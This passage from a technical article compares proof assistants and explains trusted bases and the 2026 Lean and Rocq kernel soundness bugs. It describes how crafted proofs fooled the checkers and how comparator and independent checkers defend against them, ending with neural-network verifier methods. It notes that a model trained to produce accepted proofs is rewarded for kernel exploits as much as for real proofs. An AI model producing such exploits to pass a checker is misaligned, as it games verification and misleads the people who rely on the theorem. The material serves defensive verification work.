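| HOL Light | Higher-order | Choice, infinity, extensionality | Arithmetic procedures, first-order prover | No built-in route | Floating-point algorithms, cryptographic assembly |
| HOL4 | Higher-order | As HOL Light, plus "true or false" | Simplifier, first-order provers | Translation to CakeML, with a proof | CakeML, processor models |
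| Isabelle/HOL | Higher-order | Similar to HOL4 | Sledgehammer, counterexample search | Export to ML, Haskell or Scala | seL4, AWS Nitro |
| Rocq | Dependent types | None; users may add some | Arithmetic procedures, custom tactics | Extraction to OCaml or Haskell | CompCert |
| Lean | Dependent types | Three | Simplifier, arithmetic procedures, bv_decide | Lean's own compiler, through C | SymCrypt, GPU programs |
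| Agda | Dependent types | None; users may add some | Little | Compilation through Haskell, or to JavaScript | Programming-language research |
| ACL2 | First-order, about Lisp functions | Facts about built-in Lisp functions | Automatic rewriting and induction | Direct, as Lisp | Processor arithmetic |
| PVS | Higher-order with subtypes | Classical logic | Decision procedures | Evaluation in Lisp, translation to C | Aerospace algorithms |

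In higher-order logic, variables can stand for functions and sets as well as numbers. Dependent types can depend on values, as in "list of length n", which allows a program's types to express many of its properties.

Isabelle's Sledgehammer sends a goal to several outside provers, including SMT solvers, and uses their answers as hints. Isabelle usually rebuilds the proof through its own kernel, so users don't have to trust the outside provers. Sledgehammer therefore offers much of the automation of an SMT-based verifier with a smaller trusted base.

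Existing libraries can save years of work. A proof about a braking car needs calculus, and few teams have the resources to develop that themselves. *Size of lean/mathlib* (Huch, 2025) lists eight systems with libraries of more than a million non-empty lines: ACL2, HOL4, Isabelle, Lean, Metamath, Mizar, PVS and Rocq. Wikipedia reports that by September 2025, six systems had proofs of more than 70 theorems from a list of 100 well-known ones: Isabelle, HOL Light, Lean, Rocq, Metamath and Mizar. Library size and theorem counts both favour mathematics, so a team that wants to verify C or Rust should also look for an existing model of the language.

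### What verified systems prove and assume

The seL4 project's first proof, completed in Isabelle/HOL in 2009, shows that the operating-system kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Later work proved security properties and, on some processors, extended the result to the compiled machine code, so the C compiler no longer has to be trusted there. The proofs still assume that the assembly code, start-up code and hardware are correct ("From 'verified' to 'safe'"). About a million lines of Isabelle proofs now support seL4, according to *50 years of proof assistants*, a history by one of Isabelle's creators.

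CompCert's developers wrote most of their C compiler in Rocq and proved that, whenever it compiles a program successfully, the generated assembly code behaves as the source code prescribes. The theorem covers programs that are written in a large subset of C and have no undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array. To run the compiler, the developers extract it from Rocq to OCaml, so they have to trust both the extraction and the unverified OCaml compiler.

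CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of ML, avoids this problem. Its developers proved the compiler correct in HOL4 and then ran it on its own source code inside the logic. This produced machine code and a theorem that the code implements the compiler. The checker cake_lpr uses CakeML, so its guarantee extends to its machine code. Users still have to trust HOL4, the formal model of the processor, and a small amount of code for input and output.

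A recent industrial example is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates customers' virtual machines on Amazon's servers. Amazon announced it in December 2025 after three years of work and 260,000 lines of Isabelle. The proofs show that a core subset of the Rust code meets its specification and that one customer can't read or alter another's data, as far as the specification captures this.

Proofs at this level take a lot of work. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a just-in-time compiler, which generates machine code while a program runs, and a Lean proof that extends down to the machine code. This took about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or about 75 lines per line of C. That total covers two processor architectures and includes some generated files. An earlier version needed only 45 lines per line of C, and the proof grew fastest when the developers added optimisations. For a safety-critical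 component, it can therefore be worth leaving out an optimisation that the product doesn't need.

### What can enlarge the trusted base

A kernel accepts a theorem relative to everything the proof uses, including axioms. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands for an unfinished proof and can "prove" any statement:

```
theorem wrong (n : Nat) : n + 1 = n := by sorry

theorem six_is_five : 5 + 1 = 5 := wrong 5

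#print axioms six_is_five
```

Lean warns about `sorry` in the first theorem. But the second theorem's own proof is complete, so the editor marks it with the usual blue double check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends the command in the last line, which lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. Here it prints:

```
'six_is_five' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
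```

A sound result depends on at most Lean's three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type, and `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal when a user groups them into classes. Any other axiom needs an explanation. Some extra axioms are reasonable, such as an assumption about a sensor, but a pair of contradictory axioms makes every statement provable.

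Rocq's equivalent command is `Print Assumptions`, and its placeholder is `Admitted`. A reply in the forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* warns that the command can be unreliable when modules are involved, and recommends running `coqchk`, now `rocqchk`, a separate program that rechecks compiled proof files.

**Compiled evaluation** adds to the trusted base more subtly. When a proof needs the result of a long calculation, Lean's kernel can do the calculation itself, but slowly. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and asserts the result. This adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base, along with every library annotation that tells the compiler to replace a function with faster code. If a library defines f(0) as 0 but the replacement returns 1, `native_decide` proves f(0) = 1 while the kernel can prove f(0) = 0, and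 any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

Up to version 4.28, Lean showed all calculations that rely on compiled code under one general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, each calculation has its own axiom. Breitner (2026) announced the change in *Heads up* and gives the example `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`, which comes from the bit-vector tactic `bv_decide`. A reviewer can now see how many results rely on compiled code and jump from each axiom to the tactic that added it. The Lean Language Reference describes `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy because it relies on a fixed, vetted set of code, but advises more caution with free use of `native_decide`.

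In Rocq, by contrast, the fast evaluators `vm_compute` and `native_compute` belong to the trusted kernel, so using them adds no axiom and their use doesn't appear in a list of assumptions. One participant in the Rocq thread notes that most of the related bugs came from built-in number types rather than from the evaluators.

Developers can sometimes avoid compiled evaluation. *SafeJIT* has to show that the program file on disk matches the data in the proof. Lean's kernel does this calculation itself in about 80 seconds, which is a short wait for a check that doesn't rely on the compiler.

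**Foreign code and extraction** matter when someone runs the verified program. A Lean program calls C and C++ functions for memory, strings and large numbers, and the theorems assume that these functions match their Lean definitions. The memory overflow in Lean's runtime found while testing lean-zip was an error of this kind. Isabelle and Rocq export programs to other languages, and the user must trust the translation and the other language's compiler. In 2019, Paulson and colleagues described Isabelle's translation as unverified. Researchers have since worked on verified alternatives, so a team should check which translation its project uses.

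The surrounding software can also interfere with the kernel. In Rocq, tactics share memory with the kernel, and participants in the same discussion thread confirm that a memory error elsewhere in the program could make the kernel accept a false statement. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean's check marks next to a nonsensical proof. The fault was in a low-level string function, not in the kernel.

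The kernel's check protects against unsound proofs from an AI system if the kernel is correct and the system can supply only a proof term. Klaus and colleagues write that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof, but a Lean file can also declare axioms, change the notation in which a theorem appears, or run arbitrary code during the build. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI proofs with deliberately misleading ones. It recommends that a person write the theorem in a separate file, and that a tool build the proof in isolation and compare the theorem it proves with the one the person wrote.

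### Theorems about neural networks and the code that runs them

One Lean theorem can describe the small network from the first section, and a proof of y ≤ 2.5 can go through the four possible sign combinations of z1 and z2. A network with 1,000 ReLUs may have up to 2^1000 combinations, so nobody would prove its properties this way by hand. Proof assistants are more useful for proving general theorems about networks and training, verifying the code that runs networks, and checking the output of network verifiers (see "Checkable proofs for neural-network verification").

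In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill used Lean to build Certigrad, an early example of applying a proof assistant to neural network training. Training adjusts a network's weights using the *gradient*, which measures how the error changes with each weight. A program with a faulty gradient may still learn something, so tests can easily miss the bug. Certigrad comes with a proof that the gradients it samples are correct on average. Training an image model with it gave results comparable to those from TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning library. However, the proof assumes real numbers, while the program uses floating-point numbers and an unverified C++ library for matrix operations. The proof also doesn't show that the trained network is accurate or safe.

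Other projects prove facts about learning in general. Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart's MLCert uses Rocq to prove bounds on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. These bounds hold with high probability, and only if the new data come from the same source as the training data, so they offer little assurance about how a self-driving car will perform in unfamiliar weather.

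Neural networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) verifies nine GPU kernels (programs that run on the GPU, unrelated to proof kernels) written in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language. They contain 454 instructions in total and took 34,034 lines of proof, again about 75 lines per instruction. The theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, but they also rely on 2,629 lines of definitions that describe how PTX behaves. If these definitions differ from the real hardware, the theorems may not apply to it. For each version of a program, a second theorem shows that at least one concrete launch meets the preconditions, so the correctness theorem doesn't hold trivially.

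## Errors in proof-assistant kernels and the use of independent checkers

A kernel is itself a program, and a bug in it can let a false theorem through. People usually demonstrate such a *soundness bug* by proving `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. These bugs used to be rare. The developers of MetaRocq, a project to verify Rocq's kernel, put the kernel's historical rate at about one critical bug a year. In 2026, people working with AI models began to find several at a time.

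### The bugs of 2026

In March, Tristan Stérin and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 searched several kernels for proofs of `False`. They found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. They also found two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, which are separate checkers for Lean proofs. The counts aren't a fair way to rank the systems, because the expert hints that guided the search were more precise for Rocq.

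Lean's official kernel has had bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the first fix on 22 July and credited the bug's discovery to Patrick Hulin, who had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean users can write *metaprograms*, which build definitions and proofs automatically. A malicious metaprogram could give the kernel an "opaque" definition, whose contents other proofs cannot unfold, containing a variable with no meaning outside its original context. The kernel checked for such variables in ordinary definitions and theorems, but not in opaque definitions. The attack had to run in the same process as the kernel, where a malicious metaprogram already had cruder ways to cheat.

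Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has settled whether this is true. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

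On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives this chronology in a postmortem quoted at length in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The missing check concerned *nested inductive types*. An inductive type lists the ways to build its values, and it is nested if the new type also appears inside another type:

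```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Here, a tree is a node with a list of smaller trees. To work out the induction principle for `Tree`, the kernel replaces `List Tree` with an auxiliary type, processes the simpler definition and translates the result back. Some types have a *phantom* parameter, which no constructor field mentions and which disappears from the auxiliary type. Since the kernel checked only the auxiliary type, an ill-typed argument for the phantom parameter could go undetected. Lean's front end does check these arguments, so triggering the bug required a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

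Nanoda did check the argument, but the older version didn't verify the type name in a projection, the operation that takes one field out of a structure. It therefore accepted a term in Kumar's proof that the official kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and the fix came a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggests instead that the timing reflects the recent release of models capable of finding the bug.

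More fixes followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel on 10 August. Five of them fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July. On 21 August, Lean 4.33.1 closed three more routes to `False`. Daniel Selsam, who had co-developed Certigrad and now works at OpenAI, reported all three using the company's internal models:

- **Equality:** the kernel decides by computation whether two terms are equal, but its test misses some equal pairs. A cache combined earlier answers, so the result for a pair could depend on which pairs the kernel had compared before. A crafted proof exploited this to create an induction principle whose type and computation rule disagreed.
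- **Propositions:** Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must stop users from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, two "equal" proofs containing 0 and 1 would show that 0 = 1. When the kernel couldn't tell whether something was a proposition, it assumed that it wasn't and allowed the extraction.
- **Memory:** a counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory.

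According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), all three require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for a project that only compiles its own code. AI-written proofs count as untrusted, because training a model to produce proofs that Lean accepts rewards a kernel exploit as much as a real proof.

### Checking an exported proof

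The main defence is to check the proof again outside the program that built it. lean4export writes the finished definitions and proof terms to a file, and a separate checker reads the file and verifies everything from the beginning. The checker doesn't rerun the metaprograms, which blocks attacks like the one Hulin found. But Kumar's bad definition was part of the proof itself, so the exported file still contained it.

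Chris Bailey wrote nanoda from scratch in Rust. Lean4lean is written in Lean, and Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, describes it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 besides the official C++ kernel. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, but runs 20% to 50% slower than the C++ kernel. Carneiro based its code directly on that kernel, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation". The Collatz case confirmed this, because lean4lean had copied the bug along with the official kernel's handling of inductive types.

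The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test suite for such checkers. It contains valid proofs that a checker should accept, invalid ones that it should reject, and corner cases where either answer is fine. A checker may decline a test that needs a feature it lacks, and this doesn't count as an error. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted 148 of 150 valid ones. It declined the other two.

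Developers add tests when they find bugs. One such test, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, comes from the Collatz case. Of 19 programs, 15 reject the invalid proof, including the current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. One declines and one crashes. The two that accept it are an old official kernel and a program that reads the file without checking it. Another test, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, contains a proof of `False` that nanoda once accepted. A checker should itself work out the computation rules of an induction principle and compare them with the rules in the file. Judging by the test's description, a faulty checker may instead compare the file's rules with themselves, so they always match.

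The test suite shows whether a checker has known bugs, but a perfect score is weak evidence that it has no unknown ones. Some of the 19 programs appear to be variants of nanoda, judging by names such as "nanobruijn" and "still-nanoda", so they may share its mistakes. Speed is rarely a reason to skip a second check. nanoda checks the 5.9 GB Mathlib export in 16 minutes, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists a newer checker, nano-lean, at 63 seconds.

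Rechecking a proof doesn't show that it proves the right theorem. Rute (2025) asked on Lean's discussion forum for a tool that would compare a proof with a reference statement and a list of permitted axioms. He was willing for it to reject a few valid proofs as long as it never accepted a bad one. A tool called comparator now does this job:

1. A person writes the theorem in a "challenge" file, usually with `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the permitted axioms.
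2. Comparator builds the submitted solution in a sandbox, which limits what its code can do to the computer, and exports the result.
3. It confirms that the solution proves the same theorem as the challenge file and uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It sends the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through nanoda.

The manual calls comparator the "gold standard" for proofs that may be malicious. The lighter tool lean4checker protects only against simple attacks and errors in how Lean handles definitions. Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows a sample configuration with nanoda switched off. A team that copies this configuration relies on the official kernel alone, which would have accepted Kumar's proof. Two of the five soundness bugs in the notes for Lean 4.33.0 affected comparator users who didn't also run an external checker.

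The second checker must also be up to date. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advises anyone who checks untrusted proofs to upgrade the nanoda checker along with Lean.

### Verified kernels

Several groups have tried to prove their checkers correct as well as test them. Their proofs all have to assume something about the logic itself, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic this strong can't prove its own consistency.

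MetaRocq defines Rocq's logic inside Rocq and includes a type checker, with a proof that the checker accepts exactly the terms that are well-typed under that definition. MetaRocq leaves out some parts of Rocq, such as modules. The proof assumes that computation on well-typed terms always ends, and the logic's consistency depends on this property. Users who extract the checker to OCaml rely on the same unverified steps as CompCert's users.

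Candle is a verified version of HOL Light. Its developers proved in HOL4 that every theorem it outputs is valid in higher-order logic. They used the CakeML compiler, so the proof covers the machine code and rests on the same trusted base as CakeML. The proof also assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists, which higher-order logic can't prove.

Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf built a verified checker for the proof terms that Isabelle can record. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that the checker accepts only proofs that follow the rules of Isabelle's basic logic, and then exported it to ML. Its guarantee depends on Isabelle's kernel, the export and the ML compiler being correct. The checker doesn't show that the user's axioms are consistent.

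The correctness proof for lean4lean, a checker for Lean, is unfinished. Carneiro has proved parts of the checker correct, but evidently not the part that handles inductive types, since that part contained the Collatz bug. A complete proof would have exposed the bug, because a checker that skips one of a definition's arguments can't be proved to accept only well-typed definitions. Lean's own kernel would have to check that proof, and a kernel bug could make it accept a faulty one. But a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug, since the kernel bugs of 2026 needed carefully crafted inputs.

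### A smaller kernel or more kernels

The Collatz case restarted an old argument about kernel design. Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's creators, responded in July with *Why is it all in the kernel?* on Machine Logic, arguing that kernels should do less. HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL construct inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel from much simpler rules, so a mistake in that construction can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, which is one reason it is so much larger. Paulson, as quoted in a Hacker News discussion, remarked that only systems with proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel. He doesn't claim his own approach is immune, and he points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

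De Moura relies on several independent kernels and on attacking them constantly. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), his January slides, already presented exportable, independently checked proofs as one of Lean's strengths. In the postmortem, he argues that the Collatz case supports this approach, because getting the proof past both kernels took two separate bugs. The Lean organisation has promised more testing and more independent kernels.

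The table compares the two approaches on four bugs from July and August. The entries for nanoda and lean4lean come from the postmortem and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). The last column follows from HOL Light's design.

| Bug in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean | A kernel like HOL Light's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Old version accepted the proof; current version rejects it | Had the same bug | Avoids it: inductive types are outside the kernel |
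| Equality test that depended on earlier questions | Rejected both exploits | Not reported | Avoids it: no such test |
| Extraction of data from a proof | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected | Avoids it: no such operation |
| Memory corruption through the runtime | Unaffected | Not reported, but uses the same runtime | Could have a similar bug in its own runtime |

Paulson's approach would have prevented three of the four bugs, because a smaller kernel would not have contained the code where they occurred. But it would have serious drawbacks, since Lean would lose the built-in computation that keeps its proofs short, and Mathlib depends on the current design. A more modest idea in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive is to move only the construction of nested types out of the kernel and have the kernel check the result. Lean 4.33.1 made a smaller change in this direction. The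 kernel still generates the induction principles, but it now also checks their types and computation rules.

De Moura is right that a current nanoda would have stopped Kumar's proof. But two kernels are easier to fool than their separate error rates suggest, because an attacker doesn't choose proofs at random. If each kernel wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept a randomly chosen bad proof only once in a million. In the Collatz case, however, the official kernel ignored a term, so the attacker could fill that spot with whatever the other kernel would wrongly accept. In August, the official kernel and nanoda also accepted the same false proof about propositions, while lean4lean is believed to be free of that bug. It is therefore worth using more than one extra checker, even if one of them is largely a port.

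Developers can shrink a kernel and also use independent checkers. A smaller kernel is easier to verify and to reimplement, so it would make independent checkers easier to build. Lean users can't redesign the kernel, but they can run extra checkers today.

### Faults outside the kernel

A kernel also depends on the software that runs it, which can have bugs of its own. In April, Gopinathan had an AI agent test lean-zip, a compression library with a correctness proof. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and found an overflow in the runtime function that reserves memory for arrays. *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* explains that this function adds 24 bytes to the requested size without checking that the sum fits into 64 bits. If the request is close to 2^64 bytes, the sum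 wraps around to about 23, so the program reserves only that many bytes and may then write far more.

That bug threatened programs written in Lean, but the memory bug that Selsam reported in August also threatened theorems. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when none are left. The counter had 32 bits, and a crafted input could overflow it on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The runtime would then free memory that the kernel was still using. Selsam's report extended this to a proof of `False`. Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so the bug didn't affect it.

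Lean's kernel also uses GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or later, because bugs in older versions could cause wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases previously included GMP 6.1.2. Checkers that don't use GMP would catch an error caused by these bugs.

The string-slicing fault that Trail of Bits reported in September could lead to a false proof only through compiled code. The security company's researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 for code review. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position in a string, Lean's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. With `native_decide`, which accepts the result of compiled code, a user could prove that the empty string equals a non-empty one, and use that contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits point out that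 `#print axioms` lists the extra axiom from `native_decide`. Comparator would therefore reject the proof if its user had permitted only Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, and the compiled code matched the logical definition again five days after the report.

### Theorems that do not say what was intended

Checkers are no help if the theorem itself is wrong. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car stops before it reaches an obstacle and writes this in Lean, with both distances in metres:

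```
theorem stops_in_time (distance braking : Nat) :
    0 ≤ distance - braking := Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem is meant to show that some distance is left over after braking. But `Nat` has no negative numbers, so Lean defines 10 − 15 as 0. Because every natural number is at least 0, the theorem is true for every car, even one that needs 15 metres to stop and has only 10. All the kernels would rightly accept this proof, and so would comparator if the engineer had put the same statement into the challenge file.

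Division can mislead in a similar way, because Lean defines any number divided by zero as 0. If a specification calculates the time to a collision as distance divided by speed, the result for a parked car is 0 seconds, which implies an immediate collision. Both conventions are consistent and convenient for mathematicians, but an engineer who reads the formulas in the usual way will misunderstand them.

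Lean-zip's main theorem has a different weakness, which is that it covers only data that the library's own compressor has produced. It doesn't establish that other programs can read the compressed file, or what happens when someone supplies a damaged one.

A reviewer can find many such errors by trying the statement on concrete cases, including some that should fail. If a car needs 15 metres to brake and has only 10, `stops_in_time` still holds, which shows that something is wrong. The statement `braking < distance` is correctly false for these numbers. If the engineer used it instead, Lean would reject any proof of it for all cars, so the engineer would have to add the missing assumptions about speed, brakes and road.

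## How neural-network verifiers work

Checking a network's ReLU cases one by one in Lean is feasible for two ReLUs but not for two thousand. Neural-network verifiers automate this work. They first compute bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases.

### The search for a violation

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the standard form of the problem: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) must hold. Here f is the network, P describes the input region and Q is the condition on the output. The verifier searches for an input x that satisfies P but whose output f(x) violates Q.

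The weighted sums in a network are linear, and the simplex algorithm handles linear constraints over real numbers well. Each ReLU, with input z, adds two possible cases. It is *active* if z ≥ 0 and outputs z, or *inactive* if z ≤ 0 and outputs 0. Fixing the case for every ReLU makes the whole network linear, but each added ReLU can double the number of combinations.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Verification is this hard because ReLUs can express logic. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, the clause "p or q or r" can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. For a formula made of such clauses, a network can add up one term per clause, and a few more ReLUs can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The sum can then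 reach the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve every SAT formula quickly.

### Bounding the output

Interval arithmetic is the method that requires the least computation. In the small network, z1 and z2 each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2 and y ≤ 4. This bound is too weak to prove even y ≤ 3, because the method treats z1 and z2 as independent, although z1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and z2 = 2 requires x2 = −1.

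A *linear relaxation* keeps track of such connections. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Using this for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ z1/2 + 1 + z2/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The terms with x2 cancel, and the result proves y ≤ 3.

CROWN does the same for deep networks. It starts at the output and replaces the ReLUs with straight lines, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. For an upper bound on the output, a ReLU with a negative weight needs a line below its graph instead of above it. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but the choice of α affects how tight the bound is. For example, using the same α for both ReLUs in a lower bound on y gives y ≥ αz1 + αz2 = 2αx1 ≥ −2α. If α is 1, the bound is −2, but if α is 0, the bound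 is 0, which is the true minimum. α-CROWN adjusts the α values by gradient ascent, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

Other tools calculate with sets of values. A *zonotope* is a centre plus a sum of terms, each multiplied by a free number between −1 and 1. The inputs of the small network are x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. The output of the first ReLU lies between the parallel lines z1/2 and z1/2 + 1, so the tool writes it as z1/2 + 1/2 + e3/2, with a new free number e3. After the same step for the second ReLU,

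y = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2

which lies between −1 and 3. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes.

A *star set* also allows linear constraints on the free numbers, so it can enclose the ReLU's output a in a triangle, with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ z/2 + 1, which is tighter than two parallel lines. But to find the largest value in a star set, the tool has to solve a linear optimisation problem, whereas for a zonotope it only adds up coefficients. NNV and nnenum use star sets.

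| Method | Range of y in the small network |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 |
| CROWN with α = 0 | 0 to 3 |
| Star set, without splitting | 0 to 3 |
| True range | 0 to 2 |

All of these ranges contain the true one, so the methods are sound, but none of them proves y ≤ 2.5. The methods also work for curved activation functions such as tanh, which a tool can enclose between straight lines.

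### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. Suppose a verifier splits on the sign of z1. If z1 ≤ 0, the first ReLU gives 0 and y = ReLU(z2) ≤ 2, so this part needs no further work. If z1 ≥ 0, the relaxation of the second ReLU gives y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier also splits on z2. The proof then has three cases, called leaves:

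- z1 ≤ 0: y = ReLU(z2) ≤ 2
- z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0: y = z1 ≤ 2
- z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0: y = z1 + z2 = 2x1 ≤ 2

The leaves together cover the whole input square, which proves y ≤ 2.5. There are three leaves instead of four because the first one didn't depend on the sign of z2. This effect helps far more in larger networks. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds fixed all the others.

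The bounds in a leaf should also use the leaf's own constraints. In the third leaf, y = 2x1, which over the whole square could be as low as −2. But z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 together imply x1 ≥ 0, so y can't be negative there. β-CROWN builds this into the bound. Since z1 and z2 are not negative in this leaf,

y ≥ 2x1 − β1z1 − β2z2

for any β1 and β2 that are at least 0. With both equal to 1, the right-hand side is exactly 0. The tool adjusts β along with α, so it doesn't need a separate linear solver for each leaf and can process many leaves at once on a GPU.

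A verifier can also split the input region. For the small network, cutting the range of x1 at 0 and 0.5 and drawing new lines for each part gives upper bounds on y of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which again proves y ≤ 2.5. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs produces 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a small colour image produces 2^3072 boxes. Verifiers of image classifiers therefore mostly split on ReLUs.

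Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if the tool solves each fully split leaf exactly, since each of these leaves is a linear problem. Splitting a tanh function only produces shorter curves, so the leaves do not become linear problems. Each split tightens the bounds, but they may never be tight enough to prove a claim that holds with no margin.

### Solver-based methods

Reluplex extends simplex with ReLU constraints. It stores each ReLU as a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them disagree temporarily. Suppose it searches the small network for an input with y ≥ 1.6, which would refute the claim y ≤ 1.5:

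1. All variables start at 0. To raise y to 1.6, Reluplex sets the output of the first ReLU to 1.6.
2. This ReLU's input, z1, is still 0, so Reluplex raises z1 to 1.6 as well.
3. As z1 = x1 + x2 and x1 can't exceed 1, it sets x1 to 1 and x2 to 0.6.
4. Now z2 is 0.4, but the second ReLU's output is still 0. Reluplex raises it to 0.4, which makes y = 2.

All constraints hold, so the point (1, 0.6) is a counterexample. Reluplex found it without splitting. Its developers configured it to split on a ReLU only after five failed repairs.

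Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that made up an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks took up less than 3 MB and were meant to replace a 2 GB lookup table. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the optimisation program Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. Harder properties took much longer. One concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computation and ran out of time on the other four. The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues state that their checks on rounding errors don't guarantee soundness.

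Marabou is Reluplex's successor. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it began as a complete rewrite with its own engine for linear problems.

*Mixed-integer programming* passes the case distinctions to an optimisation program such as Gurobi. For a ReLU with input z between −2 and 2 and output a, the encoding adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ 2d,  a ≤ z + 2(1 − d)

If d = 1, these constraints force a = z, and if d = 0, they force a = 0. The optimiser first lets d take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the same upper line as before, a ≤ z/2 + 1. It then branches on d. Tight bounds on z help a great deal because they replace the 2s in the encoding with smaller numbers. α,β-CROWN uses this method for smaller networks and gets the bounds from α-CROWN.

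NeuralSAT brings clause learning from SAT solvers to networks. It gives each ReLU a true/false variable, here A1 for "z1 ≥ 0" and A2 for "z2 ≥ 0". To look for y > 2.5, it might first set A1 to false. This gives the bound y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5, so it learns the clause "A1". If it then sets A2 to false, it reaches another contradiction and learns "not A1 or A2". Both variables must now be true, which also gives y ≤ 2, so the answer is unsat. Plain branch and bound might examine the same failed combination again in other branches. α,β-CROWN gets a similar benefit from *cutting planes*, extra linear constraints that exclude part of the relaxation but no real input.

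Many verifiers first look for a counterexample with a quick attack, such as random sampling or following the gradient towards a violation, and only then attempt a proof. NNV, for example, starts with simulations, then tries rough bounds, then tighter ones, and finally exact analysis.

### Comparing the tools

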